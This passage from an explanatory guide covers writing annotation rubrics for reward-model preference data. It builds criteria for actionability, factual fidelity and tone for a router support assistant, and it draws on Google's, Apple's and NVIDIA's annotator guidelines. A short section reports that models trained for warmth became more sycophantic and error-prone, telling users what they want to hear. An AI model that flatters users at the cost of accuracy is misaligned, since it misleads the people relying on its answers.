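Fifth, the team removes overlaps, so that annotators don't penalise one fault twice. To test two criteria, the team tries to write one response that does well on the first and badly on the second, and another that does the reverse. "An orange light means you have no internet connection" is faithful to the manual but gives the customer nothing to do. Response A is mostly easy to follow, but one of its steps is invented, so fidelity and actionability are separate criteria. Such a pair is hard to write for "clarity" and "ease of following the steps", so a team that has both should merge them.

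Even then, some faults could fall under more than one criterion. Response A's promise that the internet will be back "within a couple of minutes" could count under tone, or under fidelity because the manual doesn't support it and the customer may rely on it. Leaving out the advice to call the provider could count as unfaithful to the manual or as unhelpful to the customer. The team can settle such cases with a rule that false or unsupported statements count under fidelity and missing ones under actionability. The halo effect may still affect the scores, but the instructions no longer require annotators to count a fault twice.

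Last, the team states what annotators must ignore. For the router assistant, that means length, bold text, lists and confident wording. The instruction about length has to be narrow, because a long answer may be more complete or may bury the one step that matters. "Ignore length in itself, but count a missing or buried step under actionability" covers both cases. Annotators should also ignore their own favourite fixes. If they think the manual is wrong, they should report that separately and not let it affect the score.

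The company now has three criteria:

- Actionability: could a customer with no technical knowledge carry out the steps from this text, and know what to do if they fail?
- Factual fidelity: does the manual excerpt support everything the response states or promises?
- Tone: does the response acknowledge the customer's problem, without blame or impatience?

Response A does well on tone but fails on fidelity and falls somewhat short on actionability, because it never mentions the provider. Response B passes on fidelity and actionability but is weaker than A on tone, because it doesn't acknowledge that the customer has a problem.

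### Google's annotators and the people they represent

Google was giving annotators written criteria long before they were needed for chatbots. About 16,000 raters, employed by outside firms, judge its search results. Google often shows them two sets of results for the same query, one from the current search engine and one with a change it is testing. The raters work from a manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025). The edition of 11 September 2025 has 182 pages and was still current in October 2026, when Rijo (2026) described it in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*.

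In Section 0.2 of the *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, "Raters Must Represent People in their Rating Locale", Google tells annotators to work from the instructions and examples and to keep out their "personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs, or political views". It also tells them to "represent the cultural standards of your rating locale", and to inform their employer if they don't know the language and place well enough. The May 2019 edition called this section "Raters Must Represent the User". The newer heading is more practical because an annotator can know how people in Portugal search, whereas nobody can know "the user".

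Several of Google's other instructions serve the same end. Annotators have to turn off their ad blockers so that they see pages as ordinary visitors do. They also have to work out what a page is for before they rate it, because its purpose determines which criteria matter. Google doesn't rank encyclopedia pages as a class above humour pages. Enjoyment counts when it is what people are looking for. For example, Google says that results for "cute baby animal pictures" should be adorable.

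Google also rates how well a page achieves its purpose (Page Quality) separately from how well a result serves the person who searched (Needs Met). As Rijo notes, an excellent page can still fail on Needs Met by answering the wrong question.

Google's annotators combine two roles that Coyne distinguishes. They extend Google's view of what a good page is, and they supply evidence about what people in their area want. Coyne thinks mixing these roles usually fails because annotators end up trying to meet two standards, but makes an exception when the designers themselves aim to track what the community wants. Google's practice seems to fit this exception.

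Annotators may be unable to represent other people even when told to. In the experiment with step-by-step plans, people often misjudged what would help even themselves. An annotator who sets personal taste aside may only be guessing at what would help someone else. Google can check its annotators' judgments against other evidence. Rijo reports that in 2023 the company ran 16,871 experiments on live traffic as well as 124,942 side-by-side tests with annotators. A smaller company can do something similar by checking whether customers are less likely to need to come back after getting the responses its annotators choose.

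### Whether a rubric replaces one bias with another

When Google published the full manual in 2015, its employee Mimi Underwood said the guidelines "reflect what Google thinks search users want". A critic could take that as an admission that a rubric may only replace the annotators' bias with the company's, since somebody at the company decides which failures count and what annotators must ignore.

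The company's bias is worse than the annotators' in one respect, because a written rule applies to every label, while annotators' tastes vary even though they overlap. The detailed guidelines in the hate speech experiment raised agreement to 93.7%. If annotators had followed a slanted definition as faithfully, nearly all the labels would have been slanted.

For a 2025 report that Apple denied, Politico obtained two versions of the guidelines for people who evaluate Apple's AI models, about 200 of whom work in Barcelona for a contractor called Transperfect. Annotators used the first version from 2024 until early 2025. Apple issued the second in March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, Apple had removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" and added diversity policies, vaccines, elections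 and Gaza, among other subjects, to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. AppleInsider adds that mentions of Trump rose from 3 to 11, and that Apple reclassified the political use of "radical" from discriminatory to inflammatory.

Apple said that claims of a shift in its approach or policy were "completely false" and that it updates its topics regularly. Transperfect said that none of the more than 70 updates it had received within a year had changed any policy. Neither company denied the specific edits. AppleInsider, which is sympathetic to Apple, considers them routine. In its account, annotators examine responses on listed topics more closely and expect more context and evidence. Politico itself found no change in how the model should ultimately behave when asked about Trump.

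Apple's principles may have stayed the same, as the company says, but annotators work from the guidelines, and they judge responses about a topic differently once Apple adds it to the list. The published accounts show that a company can redirect hundreds of annotators at once by editing a document. They don't establish why Apple made the edits, or that any label or any answer from its models changed as a result.

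The two versions also show an advantage of writing the rules down. Politico could compare them, which nobody could have done with the private tastes of 200 people. Röttger and colleagues make this point in favour of prescriptive guidelines, because others can see the belief behind the labels and challenge it.

That works only if outsiders can see the guidelines. Apple's reached the press through leaks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) reports that an anonymous source sent a trade publication a document of about 170 pages called "Preference Ranking Guidelines". Google's manual leaked three times before the company published it in full. A published rubric may still be unfair, but outsiders can check it.

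Coyne answers the objection better by proposing that different criteria can have different judges. The company can judge style, since the product is its own. People who know the subject would judge factual accuracy, and people who can speak for the community's standards would judge offensiveness. For political controversies, such as whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, Coyne would give a representative group real authority. Each criterion would have its own annotators, wording and checks.

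For Apple's list, this would mean that people with medical knowledge judge whether an answer about vaccines is accurate, and that the criterion stays the same when the government changes. A sample of the public would judge whether the word "radical" is inflammatory. Apple would decide how formal the assistant should sound, based on its own taste.

This is more expensive than a single pool of annotators, and the company still has a role, because someone has to assign each criterion to a judge and decide what happens when the criteria conflict. Coyne admits that the proposal leaves those conflicts unresolved, and adds that any scheme with a single reward signal weighs the criteria against each other, openly or not. A company could also present its annotators as independent while writing their rules and overruling them, which would make it appear less responsible for the results than it is.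 With plain extension, it is at least clear that the company is responsible.

The router company can divide its three criteria in the same way. It can decide on tone itself, though its customers' reactions are worth knowing. It can check fidelity because it built the router and can find out what a long press on the reset button does. AI companies usually lack this advantage on questions of fact. The company is weakest at judging actionability, since its engineers find every step easy. The best judges of that are people who resemble the customers, preferably while they try the steps on a router with its cable unplugged.

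## Writing criteria for actionability, factual fidelity and tone

So far, each of the router company's criteria is a single question. Annotators also need a description of what earns a high, middle or low score, or they will each apply different thresholds. A good description lets an annotator defend a score by pointing to words in the response.

### Level descriptions an annotator can check

Wang and colleagues published the full level descriptions that NVIDIA's annotators used. Some of the phrases in them refer to something observable, and others leave the decision to taste:

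| Scale and score | Wording | What an annotator can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, 4 | "no misleading information or hallucinations" | Any misleading or invented statement |
| Correctness, 3 | "more or less aligned with what the prompt asks for" | Nothing in particular |
| Coherence, 4 | "a little hard to follow" | Nothing in particular |
| Coherence, 3 | "some inconsistencies or contradictions" | Statements that conflict |
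| Verbosity, 4 | "on the longer side" | Nothing in particular |
| Verbosity, 2 | Text could still go before the response is "at a bare minimum" | Words to cross out |
| Helpfulness, 4 | "mostly helpful" | Nothing in particular |

The line between 4 and 3 on correctness is the clearest. A response can omit a small amount of information and still get a 4, but one invented fact rules out a 4, so Response A can get at most a 3. The line between 3 and 2 is less clear. A 3 allows "minor hallucinations", while a 2 is for responses that are mostly wrong or incomplete and may contain several. Most of Response A's steps are right, which suggests a 3, but a customer who lost their Wi-Fi settings wouldn't consider the reset step a minor error. Two careful annotators could both follow the guidelines and give different scores.

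Worked examples make some of the other scales more definite, so annotators can apply them regardless of personal taste. If someone asks a yes-or-no question, "yes" counts as succinct, and an answer that restates the question and adds an explanation counts as verbose. A response to a Chinese prompt loses four points on coherence if it is in Japanese but only two if it is in English, since the user probably reads English.

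The helpfulness scale is circular because its levels are defined by the word "helpful": a 4 is "mostly helpful" with some room for improvement, and a 3 is "partially helpful". Annotators must justify the score in two to ten sentences, without vague statements or phrases like "I think that", so they have to supply the detail that the level descriptions lack. But helpfulness is the first thing they consider when choosing between two responses, so the scale with the vaguest wording has the most influence on the label.

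Apple's guidelines also mix specific criteria with personal liking. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, received the leaked document and summarised it in *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines*. A response may miss a requested word count by about 5% and still follow its instructions fully, and annotators flag one that mentions the American tax authority in reply to a British tax question. But when annotators compare two responses, the guidelines suggest that they imagine being the user and ask "which response would YOU rather receive?", which leaves room for personal liking.

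Clearer wording probably helps annotators agree, but the evidence is mixed. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which annotators scored the same five qualities. These are the weighted kappas before and after the team clarified difficult cases, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings of each response:

| Quality | At first | After the changes |
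|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 |

Annotators agreed least on coherence, perhaps because the scores varied little rather than because the criterion was poorly worded. Nearly all the responses were coherent, averaging 3.64 on a scale from 0 to 4, and such low variation tends to lower kappa. Annotators agreed on helpfulness as much as on correctness, even though helpfulness is harder to define. The two scores had a correlation of 0.94 in the final data, so annotators seem to have judged helpfulness largely by correctness. They might agree less on responses like those in the router example, where the friendlier answer is less accurate.

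### Actionability

A response is actionable if the customer can take the next step from the text alone. Health researchers have already tested a criterion like this on leaflets and videos for patients. Their checklist, the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), has 19 items on whether people can understand the material and seven on whether they can act on it. The seven ask whether the material:

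- clearly identifies at least one action
- addresses the reader directly when describing actions
- breaks actions into manageable, explicit steps
- provides a tool, such as a checklist, wherever one would help
- explains how to do any calculations
- explains how to use any charts or diagrams
- includes pictures wherever they would make the instructions easier to follow

The user's guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives examples that pass and fail each item. Telling parents to make sure their children wear helmets on every bike ride passes the first item. A statistic about how many cyclists died without a helmet fails it, because readers have to work out what to do. "Eat less salt" fails the third item, but a limit of one teaspoon a day passes, along with advice to check food labels and ask for low-salt dishes in restaurants. Words that people can interpret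 differently, such as "regularly" or "deeply", also fail under the guide.

PEMAT's developers needed four rounds of testing to get reasonable agreement between raters. In the first round, eight raters had only the checklist and a four-point scale, and they agreed poorly. The developers switched to agree-or-disagree answers and later added the user's guide. In the last round, two raters discussed their disagreements on four practice items before scoring 46 leaflets and videos. They agreed on 82% of the actionability judgements, with a kappa of 0.58.

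Agreement was lowest on the first item, whether the material clearly identifies an action. Raters gave the same answer 74% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.35. The developers dropped other items that scored below 0.40 but kept this one because it is so central to actionability. The word "clearly" may be the problem, since two raters can find the same action but disagree about whether it is clear. The item on explicit steps reached 0.52. Open-ended wording didn't always lead to disagreement. On the item about tools, raters have to mark the material down if they can think of a useful tool it lacks, and kappa was still 0.71.

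The developers also tested whether the scores predicted how well readers could answer questions about the content and about what they should do. They gave 47 adults two items each from a set of 12. Participants correctly answered 76% of the questions about what to do for materials that scored above 70% on actionability, compared with 63% for the rest. The understandability scores didn't predict comprehension (76% and 75%). The set of materials was small and participants only described what they would do, but the actionability result is evidence of validity, which NVIDIA's agreement figures can't provide.

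Specialists have since used PEMAT on text written by chatbots. In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s Effectiveness for Arabic Dry Mouth Patient Education*, two experts in oral medicine agreed on 94.1% of their judgements (kappa = 0.77), probably helped by their similar backgrounds. They disagreed on only one item, whether the material provided a summary.

The router company can use the first three actionability items almost as they are. Its answers rarely involve charts or calculations, so it can leave out the items about them. PEMAT has no item on what to do when the steps don't work. The team adds one, because the lack of this guidance was the main failure in 9 of the 50 conversations it read. The team then asks annotators, "Could someone who has never opened a router's settings carry out every step from this text, and would they know what to do if the steps failed?"

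| Score | Level description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Every step names an action and the thing to do it to, with any waiting time. No step in the manual is missing, and the response covers what to do if the steps fail. | Response B |
| Middle | The customer could carry out at least one step as written, but another is vague or missing, or the response doesn't cover what to do if the steps fail. | Response A, which never mentions the provider |
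| Low | The customer couldn't carry out any step as written. | "Please check your network settings and try again." |

Response B's instruction to check that the cable is "firmly in the WAN port" is a borderline case. A customer may not know what a WAN port is. The team could decide that a name counts as explicit if the customer can read it on the router, and that any other technical name needs an explanation. AHRQ's guide warns about words like "firmly". But a customer who pushes the plug in has done the step, however they understand the word, so the team accepts it and records the decision in case another annotator asks.

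Formatting is the surface trait that annotators are most likely to mistake for actionability. "1. Check your setup. 2. Optimise your network. 3. Monitor your connection" looks like instructions, especially with the verbs in bold, but the customer can't follow any of it. Annotators can guard against this by asking what the customer would physically do at each step.

Like the router company's criterion, PEMAT doesn't measure accuracy. Response A's reset step specifies which button to press, where it is, how long to hold it and what sign to watch for. It is the most explicit step in either response, but following it erases the customer's settings.

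### Factual fidelity

A true statement about routers may not appear in the manual, and the manual may contain a mistake, so checking whether a response is true is different from checking whether the manual supports it. According to Search Engine Land, Apple's guidelines separate these checks. Factual correctness means that a response is accurate about the world. Contextual correctness applies when the user supplies a passage or the answer depends on earlier conversation, and the response must then rely on that material alone. Adding outside information makes the response "not truthful", even if the information is accurate.

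*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) introduces a precise test for the second question, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement passes if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to the source, [statement]" is correct. The test doesn't cover whether the source itself is right, so that needs a separate check.

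In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The annotator first works out what the reply means in context: Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. The source says that he was born in February 1943 and that the album came out in November 1968. Annotators may do simple arithmetic, so the statement passes.

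Annotators judged each response in two stages. They first read it without the source and decided whether they could understand it. If they could, they saw the source and judged whether it fully supported the response. The researchers hid the source at first because annotators who can see it tend to use it to fill gaps in an unclear response. Under the second-stage instructions, a response failed if it was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even a small detail.

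Nine full-time annotators judged the responses, with five judging each one. They first practised on a pilot set with written justifications, and the researchers corrected common mistakes. Pairs of annotators agreed 88% to 92% of the time across four datasets on whether the source supported the response. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of annotators, was between 0.69 and 0.79.

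The annotators agreed less with two of the researchers than with each other. The two researchers judged 50 examples from each of two datasets, and their agreement with the annotators was 86% (alpha 0.61) for news summaries and 78% (0.54) for answers in a conversation. The researchers were stricter about vague sources, for instance when an answer said that John Mayer had created a charitable fund but the passage called the fund's creator only "mayer". So the annotators agreed with each other partly because they were lenient about the same things.

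A high score on this test doesn't show that an answer is good. A system that built news summaries by copying sentences from the article passed 99.4% of the time, one that wrote its own sentences passed 87.2%, and journalists' highlights for the same kind of article passed only 54.1%. A rubric that relied on fidelity alone would therefore favour copying. Response B is almost a copy of the manual, and it also needs to do well on actionability because a passage copied from the wrong page would be just as faithful.

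### Checking a response claim by claim

Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge each response as a whole, reasoning that one unsupported part makes the whole response unsupported. They also note that statements can each match the source but mislead together, for example by describing events in the wrong order. But annotators who compare two flawed responses need to know which parts are wrong, so they can check each response one claim at a time and then reread it for order and overall impression.

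To do this, an annotator splits the response into statements that could be right or wrong independently, and rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself. "This refreshes the link" becomes "Holding the reset button refreshes the link with the provider." An instruction isn't true or false, so the annotator checks whether the manual gives the same instruction for the same problem. The annotator then looks for the sentence in the manual that supports each statement and marks the statement as supported, contradicted or absent. For Response A, the result is:

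| Claim in Response A | Manual excerpt |
|---|---|
| An orange light is very easy to fix | Absent |
| The customer will be back online in no time | Contradicted, since the fault may need the provider |
| Push the cable firmly into the WAN port | Supported (step 1) |
| Unplug the router, wait 30 seconds and plug it back in | Supported (step 2) |
| Hold the reset button for 15 seconds | Absent |
| Holding the reset button refreshes the link with the provider | Absent |
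| Holding the reset button clears the problem for good | Absent |
| The internet will be back within a couple of minutes | Contradicted, since the light may still be orange after five |

Response A's apology and its offer of further help make no claim about the router, so they don't appear in the table.

The manual supports two of the eight claims, but that proportion shouldn't be the score. If Response A dropped its promises and kept the reset step, a larger share of its claims would be supported, but customers would still lose their settings. NVIDIA's guidelines illustrate this with a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. The first answer is better despite having more mistakes, because it gets the winner right.

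The router company's question is "Does the manual excerpt support everything the response states or promises?" Its level descriptions depend on what an error could cost the customer:

| Score | Level description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | The manual supports every step, statement and promise. | Response B |
| Middle | Every step comes from the manual. The response adds or changes some other detail, but the customer would lose no more than a few minutes if it were wrong. | The manual's steps, plus "The router takes a minute to start up." |
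| Low | The response adds a step, or adds or changes a detail that could cost the customer more than a few minutes. | Response A |

Any added step earns a low score, because an annotator can't tell from the excerpt what an unfamiliar button does. Added statements are harder to judge. "The router takes a minute to start up" is probably true and useful, and if it is wrong, the customer waits slightly too long. "Your internet will be up again within a couple of minutes" earns a low score, because a customer who believes it may spend the evening waiting when the fault is with the provider.

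Omissions can also be borderline. The team has already decided that missing steps count under actionability. But a response that tells the customer to call the provider and leaves out "after five minutes" changes the manual's instruction, so the error counts under fidelity. The response gets a middle score because the customer would lose only the time spent on a needless call.

Precise, confident wording is the trait annotators most easily mistake for fidelity. The reset step "Hold for 15 seconds, until the light blinks" sounds like a manual, and annotators are poor at noticing errors in confident text. Claim-by-claim checking helps because annotators must find a supporting sentence before marking a claim as supported, and the reset step has none.

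### What annotators may look up

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA let annotators check facts with a search engine, using sources anyone can read for free, but banned AI tools. They hired specialists for questions that needed expertise, requiring a relevant degree for science and engineering and work experience for software. They also dealt with facts that change over time. Spain won its fourth European championship in July 2024, so an answer that said Spain had won three titles lost points unless it included a date, such as "as of July 2021".

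Apple tells annotators to treat a claim as not truthful if they cannot verify it after a reasonable search. This rule is easy to apply and discourages fabrication, but it penalises correct answers on specialist subjects. Rashkin and colleagues instead let annotators flag a source that was too technical for them, which removed the item from that annotator's queue. NVIDIA avoided part of the problem by excluding requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Both approaches prevent guessing, but if a team discards the difficult items, its reward model gets no training on them.

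For the router assistant, annotators may consult the excerpt and the full manual, but not forums or other chatbots. A step that appears in neither document is unsupported, so annotators don't have to find out whether it works. They would also learn from the full manual's page on the reset button that Response A's extra step does damage, which they couldn't learn from the excerpt alone.

Sometimes a response makes a claim that no manual covers, such as that the customer's provider has an outage. Annotators should mark the claim "can't verify" and pass it to a support engineer who can check it. The same engineer can deal with suspected mistakes in the manual. Annotators then score only faithfulness, while someone who knows the product decides what is true.

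### Tone

"Pleasant" describes the annotator's reaction. A tone criterion is easier to apply if it names something the response does, such as acknowledging the problem. Research on emotional support gives some idea of which behaviours people can judge consistently. In Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, three experts, a group of crowdworkers and several language models judged 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. They answered 21 questions drawn from four existing or new sets. The weighted kappas for six of them were:

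| What annotators judged | Experts with each other | Crowdworkers with experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Validating the person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
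| Communicating an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

The experts agreed most on behaviour visible in the text, such as giving advice or asking questions, and least on whether the supporter had communicated an understanding of someone's feelings. The researchers compared the model with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's ratings, so the model's better figures in places don't mean it is a better judge than the experts.

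Experts agreed most, on average (0.60), on a set of questions that mostly asked how far a reply would make someone feel "understood", "accepted" or "seen". Nobody can observe these feelings in a transcript, so visible behaviour doesn't explain all the results. But the experts' answers to eight of the set's nine questions overlapped so much that they may have been recording a single general impression. Listing empathy, care and validation as separate criteria therefore adds little to a rubric.

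Dismissal is the hardest behaviour to label for a company that hires ordinary annotators or uses a model. One supporter in the study wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. Four crowdworkers each read it differently, as validation, encouragement to say more, understanding and dismissal. A model can agree well with experts on average and still fail on the behaviour that matters most. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed well with the experts overall, with a median kappa of 0.60, but hardly at all on whether a reply was dismissive.

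Crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect the crowdworkers gave supporters credit for meaning well. Brief training may not fix this, since one group of crowdworkers still didn't match the experts' consistency after an hour of training.

However, the experts' judgement may not match how a reply feels to its recipient. One set of conversations included ratings from the people seeking support. On six of the nine questions, crowdworkers came closer to those ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Neither kappa is high, and politeness may have inflated the ratings from both crowdworkers and support seekers. A company that wants to know whether its customers feel dismissed will still have to ask some of them.

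A lost internet connection is also less serious than the troubles in that study, and a customer who wants it restored may not want to explore their feelings about it. The router company's tone criterion therefore covers only a few behaviours that suit the situation: "Does the response acknowledge the customer's problem without blaming them, sounding impatient or playing the problem down?"

| Score | Level description | Example |
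|---|---|---|
| High | The response acknowledges this customer's problem and doesn't blame them, show impatience or play the problem down. | "Sorry you've lost your connection", followed by the steps; Response A |
| Middle | The response does none of these things. | Response B |
| Low | The response blames the customer, shows impatience or plays the problem down. | "As the manual explains, you need to plug the cable in properly." |

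Unsupported promises count against fidelity, so "we'll have you back online in no time" doesn't lower Response A's score for tone. "It's nothing to get upset about" makes no claim about the router, but it gets a low score for tone because it plays the problem down.

"This happens to a lot of our customers" is a borderline case. Some people would find it comforting, while others would hear the same dismissal that the experts heard in "we all wish things were different". The sentence doesn't acknowledge what this customer has lost, but it doesn't blame them or call the loss unimportant. The team gives it a middle score and adds it to the guidelines as an example.

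Annotators may mistake signs of friendliness, such as exclamation marks, emojis and repeated apologies, for good tone. Under these level descriptions, one short acknowledgement earns the full score, and three more sentences of sympathy don't raise it. This limits how much a model can gain by being effusive.

### Whether warmth costs accuracy

Recent research suggests that it is risky for a company to reward as much warmth as its customers will tolerate, even if it also requires the facts to be right. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained this way became less reliable and more sycophantic.

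The study's instructions for making responses warmer required every factual detail to stay the same and additions to be brief. They ruled out emojis and unprompted greetings, and limited filler words. The warmth had to come from empathy specific to the person's situation, caring language, validation of their feelings, and "sincere reassurance and encouragement". If the rewriting followed these instructions, false statements in the training examples can't explain the models' loss of reliability. Choosing warm responses that are also accurate may therefore not be enough to keep a model accurate.

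In *Los chatbots de inteligencia artificial "amables" cometen hasta 30% más errores*, Trujillo Velásquez (2026) reports on research in which friendly models made 10% to 30% more errors. If that is a relative increase, an assistant that used to make 100 errors would make 110 to 130. The article describes these chatbots as telling users what they want to hear, which goes well beyond being polite. The router company's criterion rewards only a brief acknowledgement. "Sorry you've lost your connection" is true whatever is wrong with the router, but reassurance would be false if the problem turned out to be hard to fix. Rewarding the acknowledgement may not cause the same increase in errors, though the company would need to test that on its own model.

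Friendly wording can also make errors more harmful. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for checking the information made them more sceptical. A sympathetic opening may also make annotators less suspicious of what follows. The router company can reduce that risk by having them check every claim against the manual before they score the tone.

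## Scales, checklists and criteria written for each prompt

The router company has described three levels for each criterion, but it could record judgements in other ways. Annotators could answer yes/no checks, such as "Does the response add a step that isn't in the manual?" They could also skip the scores and say which response is better and by how much. Each form keeps some information and loses the rest:

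| Form | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no check | Whether a response meets one condition | How badly it fails, and any fault without a check |
| Scale with described levels | Roughly how good a response is on one criterion | Differences between responses at the same level |
| Comparison with a strength | Which response is better, and by how much | Whether either is good enough, and why one won |
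| "Equal" | That the annotator sees no difference worth recording | Whether both are good or both are bad |
| "Neither is valid" | That both responses fail | Any difference between the two failures |

Suppose a third answer, Response C, has all of Response A's steps, including the reset, but none of its promises. Both A and C get a low score for fidelity and fail the check on added steps. A direct comparison would favour C, because it doesn't leave the customer waiting for a connection that may not return. But the label "C is better" doesn't show that both answers wipe the customer's settings.

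The halo effect can influence whatever the form leaves to the annotator's judgment. On a scale, an annotator who can't decide between two levels is likely to follow their overall impression. A yes/no check leaves less room for this if the answer is visible in the text. In an overall comparison, the annotator reports the overall impression itself, so anything that influenced it also affects the label.

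The order of the questions may matter too. Asking about separate criteria first gives annotators a chance to examine each one before they pick a favourite. In the PRISM dataset, participants scored responses overall, finished the conversation, and only then scored their favourite on qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, so they already had a choice to defend. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of the overall scores in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They found that length, formatting and the wording of refusals, which the survey never mentioned, were at least as closely related to the scores as text measures of the qualities it did mention.

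### Comparing and scoring

Comparing two things is often easier than scoring one, because scoring requires a consistent standard across items. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) gives this reason for having two researchers compare 400 pairs of chatbot conversations. The researchers could answer "cannot tell", and they agreed well (kappa 0.83). *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a 2007 study in which annotators took longer and agreed less when they scored texts than when they ranked them.

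The advantage of comparisons over scores can be small. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five people judged the look of images. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.373 for their comparisons and 0.306 for comparisons derived from their scores. All five gave the same answer for 42.4% of pairs and identical scores to only 5.7% of images, but these percentages exaggerate the difference because a comparison had three possible answers and the scale had five.

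Comparing outputs helps less when they don't differ on the quality being judged. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found ranking more reliable than scoring for the coherence of summaries, but not for repetition. Most of the summaries had no repetition, and annotators couldn't declare a tie, so their rankings may have been arbitrary. After a pilot, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used a yes/no question about whether a reply was reasonable instead of a comparison. People seemed to treat a reply as either reasonable or not, so asking which of two was more reasonable only added noise. The study also cut its scale for style from five levels to three because participants found five confusing.

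A company can therefore choose a different form for each criterion. For example, it can use a yes-or-no question to check whether a response adds steps that aren't in the manual, and let two faithful responses tie on fidelity. It can use a scale to rate how easily a customer could follow the steps, since that is a matter of degree.

The form can also change which response wins. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, either one at a time or side by side. The two methods gave inconsistent results for 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of this is probably ordinary inconsistency, since people in the test described earlier changed their choice about a third of the time when they judged the same pairs again after three days. The researchers suggest that annotators also pay attention to different qualities when they can see both responses.

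### Scores and comparisons of the same responses

To find out which form makes better training data, a team needs both for the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected them for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. Annotators first scored each response on NVIDIA's five criteria, then compared the two on its scale from −3 to +3. The guidelines describe when to use each option:

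| Option | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | The responses follow instructions equally well and are equally correct, and any difference is minor or "a matter of personal preference" |
| Better | One response is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate |
| Much better | Only one response is correct, only one follows the instructions, or they differ greatly in readability |
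| Neither is valid | Neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer |

The table gives only the main cases. With descriptions like these, an annotator can justify the strength of a preference in the same way as a score. For example, an annotator could rate Response B much better than Response A because A gives a wrong instruction.

The lowest preference strength, "slightly better", openly allows personal liking, and it was the merged label for about 43% of the pairs left for training. The guidelines limit the effect of personal liking with a tie-break that replaces taste with a rule others can see and dispute. If two responses are equal in every other way, annotators should prefer the shorter one.

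Annotators' comparisons mostly matched their scores, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness. The two weren't independent, though, because annotators had scored the responses just before comparing them. The comparisons did add some detail, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

However, comparisons weren't clearly more reliable. Their weighted kappa was 0.49, about the same as the 0.47 for the original helpfulness scores. It rose to 0.88 after the team removed outlying votes, disputed pairs and ties.

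The team then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One learned to predict helpfulness scores directly. Others learned from the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The most successful way of including the strength was to multiply the usual loss by it:

loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair with a large difference therefore has three times the weight of one that may come down to taste. The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher:

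| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons without the strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons with the strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then comparisons with the strength | 93.7 |

The difference between scores and comparisons with a preference strength is too small to favour either. Leaving out the strength lowered the score by 1.2 points, to 91.5. Including it didn't always help, though, as a version that pushed the chosen response's lead to grow with the strength also scored 91.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the data matters less than whether the training uses everything annotators recorded.

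These results suggest that a company can choose the form its annotators find easiest to use consistently, and that collecting both may help a little. They don't show which form would suit a particular product, because RewardBench covers general chat, safety and reasoning.

### "Equal", "neither" and "can't judge"

Wang and colleagues left out an "equal" option because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. Annotators' choices still averaged out to zero for 22% of pairs, and some of those pairs were probably ties that an "equal" option would have recorded directly. But a tired annotator can use that option to avoid a hard choice.

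The "Neither is valid" option keeps annotators from having to reward one wrong answer over another for no good reason. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. One response gives 8 p.m. and the other 10 p.m., but the correct answer is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day.

Some projects combine these options into one label. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how people and models evaluate multilingual answers, annotators used "both are equal" as a last resort. The label also covered pairs in which both answers were "garbage" and pairs the annotators couldn't analyse. A team that sees this label can't tell whether the models did well or badly, or whether the annotator needed help.

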